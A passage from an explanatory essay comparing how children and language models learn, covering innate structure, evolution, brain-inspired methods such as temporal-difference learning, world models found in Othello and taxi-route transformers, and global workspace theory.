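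This matters for Noam Chomsky's argument that the speech children hear fits many different grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. English speakers turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, not the first. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on under 10 million words from conversations with children, and found that the networks behaved more as if the rule were to move the first "is". But Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 challenge had learned a wide range of constructions, including difficult ones. A general learner can pick up a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but perhaps not all of it.

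### Whether evolution makes the comparison fair

A newborn benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts from random parameters, so one could count a language model's training as a substitute for both evolution and childhood. A commenter on Lampinen's essay doubts that training by gradient descent is a reasonable stand-in for evolution. The commenter takes the difference in data between children and models as a sign that models lack innate structure and that researchers should build more of it in.

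The genome has 6 billion bits, while the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter language model, at 16 bits each, take up more than a trillion. The genome therefore can't hold much of what such a model learns from text. Evolution can instead pass on a good way of learning, including which signals to attend to, what to expect of objects and faces, and what to find rewarding.

Such preparation can make learning much faster. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe mice that needed about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67 per cent accuracy on a standard two-option laboratory task. In a maze that resembled a burrow, mice learned the route through a series of junctions after about ten rewards, roughly a thousand times faster, because they had evolved for that kind of problem. Carvalho and Lampinen warn against reading this as a difference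 in a single learning rate, but the comparison suggests that animals owe much of their efficiency to a good match between their biases and their world.

Children also take in far more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times the amount of text used to train a large language model. But blind children learn to talk, mostly on a similar schedule, so the volume of visual data can't explain the difference in language learning.

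It is therefore unfair to compare the learning methods of children and machines by counting words. But children do prove that a learner whose inborn part fits into the genome can acquire language from 100 million words and ordinary experience. Builders could look for such a learner by studying children and brains, or through automated trial and error. It would be most useful where examples are scarce. A new employee, for instance, learns one company's habits from a few weeks of examples, and nobody can supply a trillion words about those habits.

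### What AI has borrowed from brains

Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of the brain. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine that could read holes in a punched card, and the *New York Times* called it an electronic "brain", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Research on the visual cortex inspired the layout of convolutional networks.

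Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed with Andrew Barto, grew partly out of psychologists' models of how animals learn to anticipate rewards. The method learns the value V of each situation, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. After moving from situation s to situation s′ and receiving a reward r, it changes its earlier estimate to

V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose that a backgammon program puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, and one move later at 70 per cent. With α = 0.1 and no reward yet, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 per cent, without waiting for the end of the game. Gerald Tesauro used this method in the early 1990s to train a backgammon program that played almost as well as the best people. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the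 activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely resembles the quantity in the brackets. In this case, an engineering method also helped to explain the brain.

These borrowings were broad principles rather than detailed mechanisms, and most are decades old. Much of what makes current language models work came from elsewhere. Researchers introduced the attention mechanism in 2014 to improve machine translation, and few neuroscientists think the brain calculates gradients the way training software does.

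Lampinen values the methods of cognitive science more than its specific findings, and he gives the work of his colleague Stephanie Chan, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, as an example. Chan wanted to know why language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without being trained to do so. Linguists had long known that a few words are very common while most are rare, and that a rare word, once used, tends to recur in the same document. Chan trained networks on artificial data in which she could vary both properties, and found that together they were enough to produce the ability. Her work explains an ability that language models already had, and it required careful experiments more than a theory of the mind.

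In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, called for a large investment in "NeuroAI", arguing that neuroscience had driven progress in AI before and would do so again. They argued that the hard part of intelligence is what animals share, such as moving through a cluttered world and coping with surprises, and proposed testing whether an artificial beaver or squirrel behaves as capably as a real one. Adam Marblestone, one of the co-authors, suggests that evolution may have given different brain areas their own detailed training objectives, which switch on at different stages of development, according to Web Directions' summary, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Language models mostly start with a single objective, predicting the next token. If Marblestone is right, researchers could discover the brain's objectives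 and use them without copying its circuits.

So far, the evidence favours Lampinen's view for language, mathematics and software, where it is hard to name a component of today's leading models that came from a recent discovery about the brain. There is less evidence about physical skills, which Zador and his colleagues emphasised most. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris takes a third view. He told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

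### Mechanisms that nobody built in

Training alone might also produce some of the missing mechanisms. Carvalho and Lampinen note that networks trained only to do a task, such as recognising objects or predicting words, develop internal representations that share many features with those in the brain. But this is a correlation between two complicated systems, and a small artificial example allows a much more exact test.

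In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on about 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network's input was only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board or the discs' colours, and it had to predict a legal next move. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predictions was illegal.

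Li and his colleagues then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal values. The probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when they applied it to an untrained network. To test whether the first network used this information, they changed its internal values until the probe read a disc as having the other colour. The network's predictions changed to the moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built a model of the board and was using it. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found a simpler description of that model. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white.

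A learned model can also be badly wrong where training did not test it. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. This is almost exactly Pearl's example of the roadblock, and the network behaved more like a list of turns than a map. Networks trained on random journeys, which cover far more of the possible wrong turns, recovered much better. Whether training produces a usable model therefore depends heavily on the data.

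Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s, describes how thought is organised. It holds that the mind consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace from which all of them can use it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like representations in language models, although nobody had designed the models to follow Baars's theory.

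The resemblance supports only modest conclusions. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a common set of values, so the architecture already provides part of what a workspace does. Patrick Butlin and colleagues argued in 2023 that this shared channel is not a workspace in Baars's sense, because it has room for everything at once and so does not force processes to compete for access. Evidence for a workspace would have to include a bottleneck that forces this competition, as well as experiments like Li's in which changing the shared contents changes what many different processes do. Even that evidence would show only a similarity of organisation, not that the models think by the same steps as people, let alone that they are conscious.

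The theory's history also suggests a less surprising explanation. If engineers, evolution and gradient descent all arrived at a shared workspace, the reason may be that it is a good way to coordinate many specialised processes, whether or not they belong to a mind. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* traces the theory back to AI, citing Oliver Selfridge's image-recognition system of the 1950s, whose modules competed for attention, and Allen Newell's picture of mathematicians gathered around a blackboard. Hearsay-II used such a blackboard to recognise speech in the 1970s.
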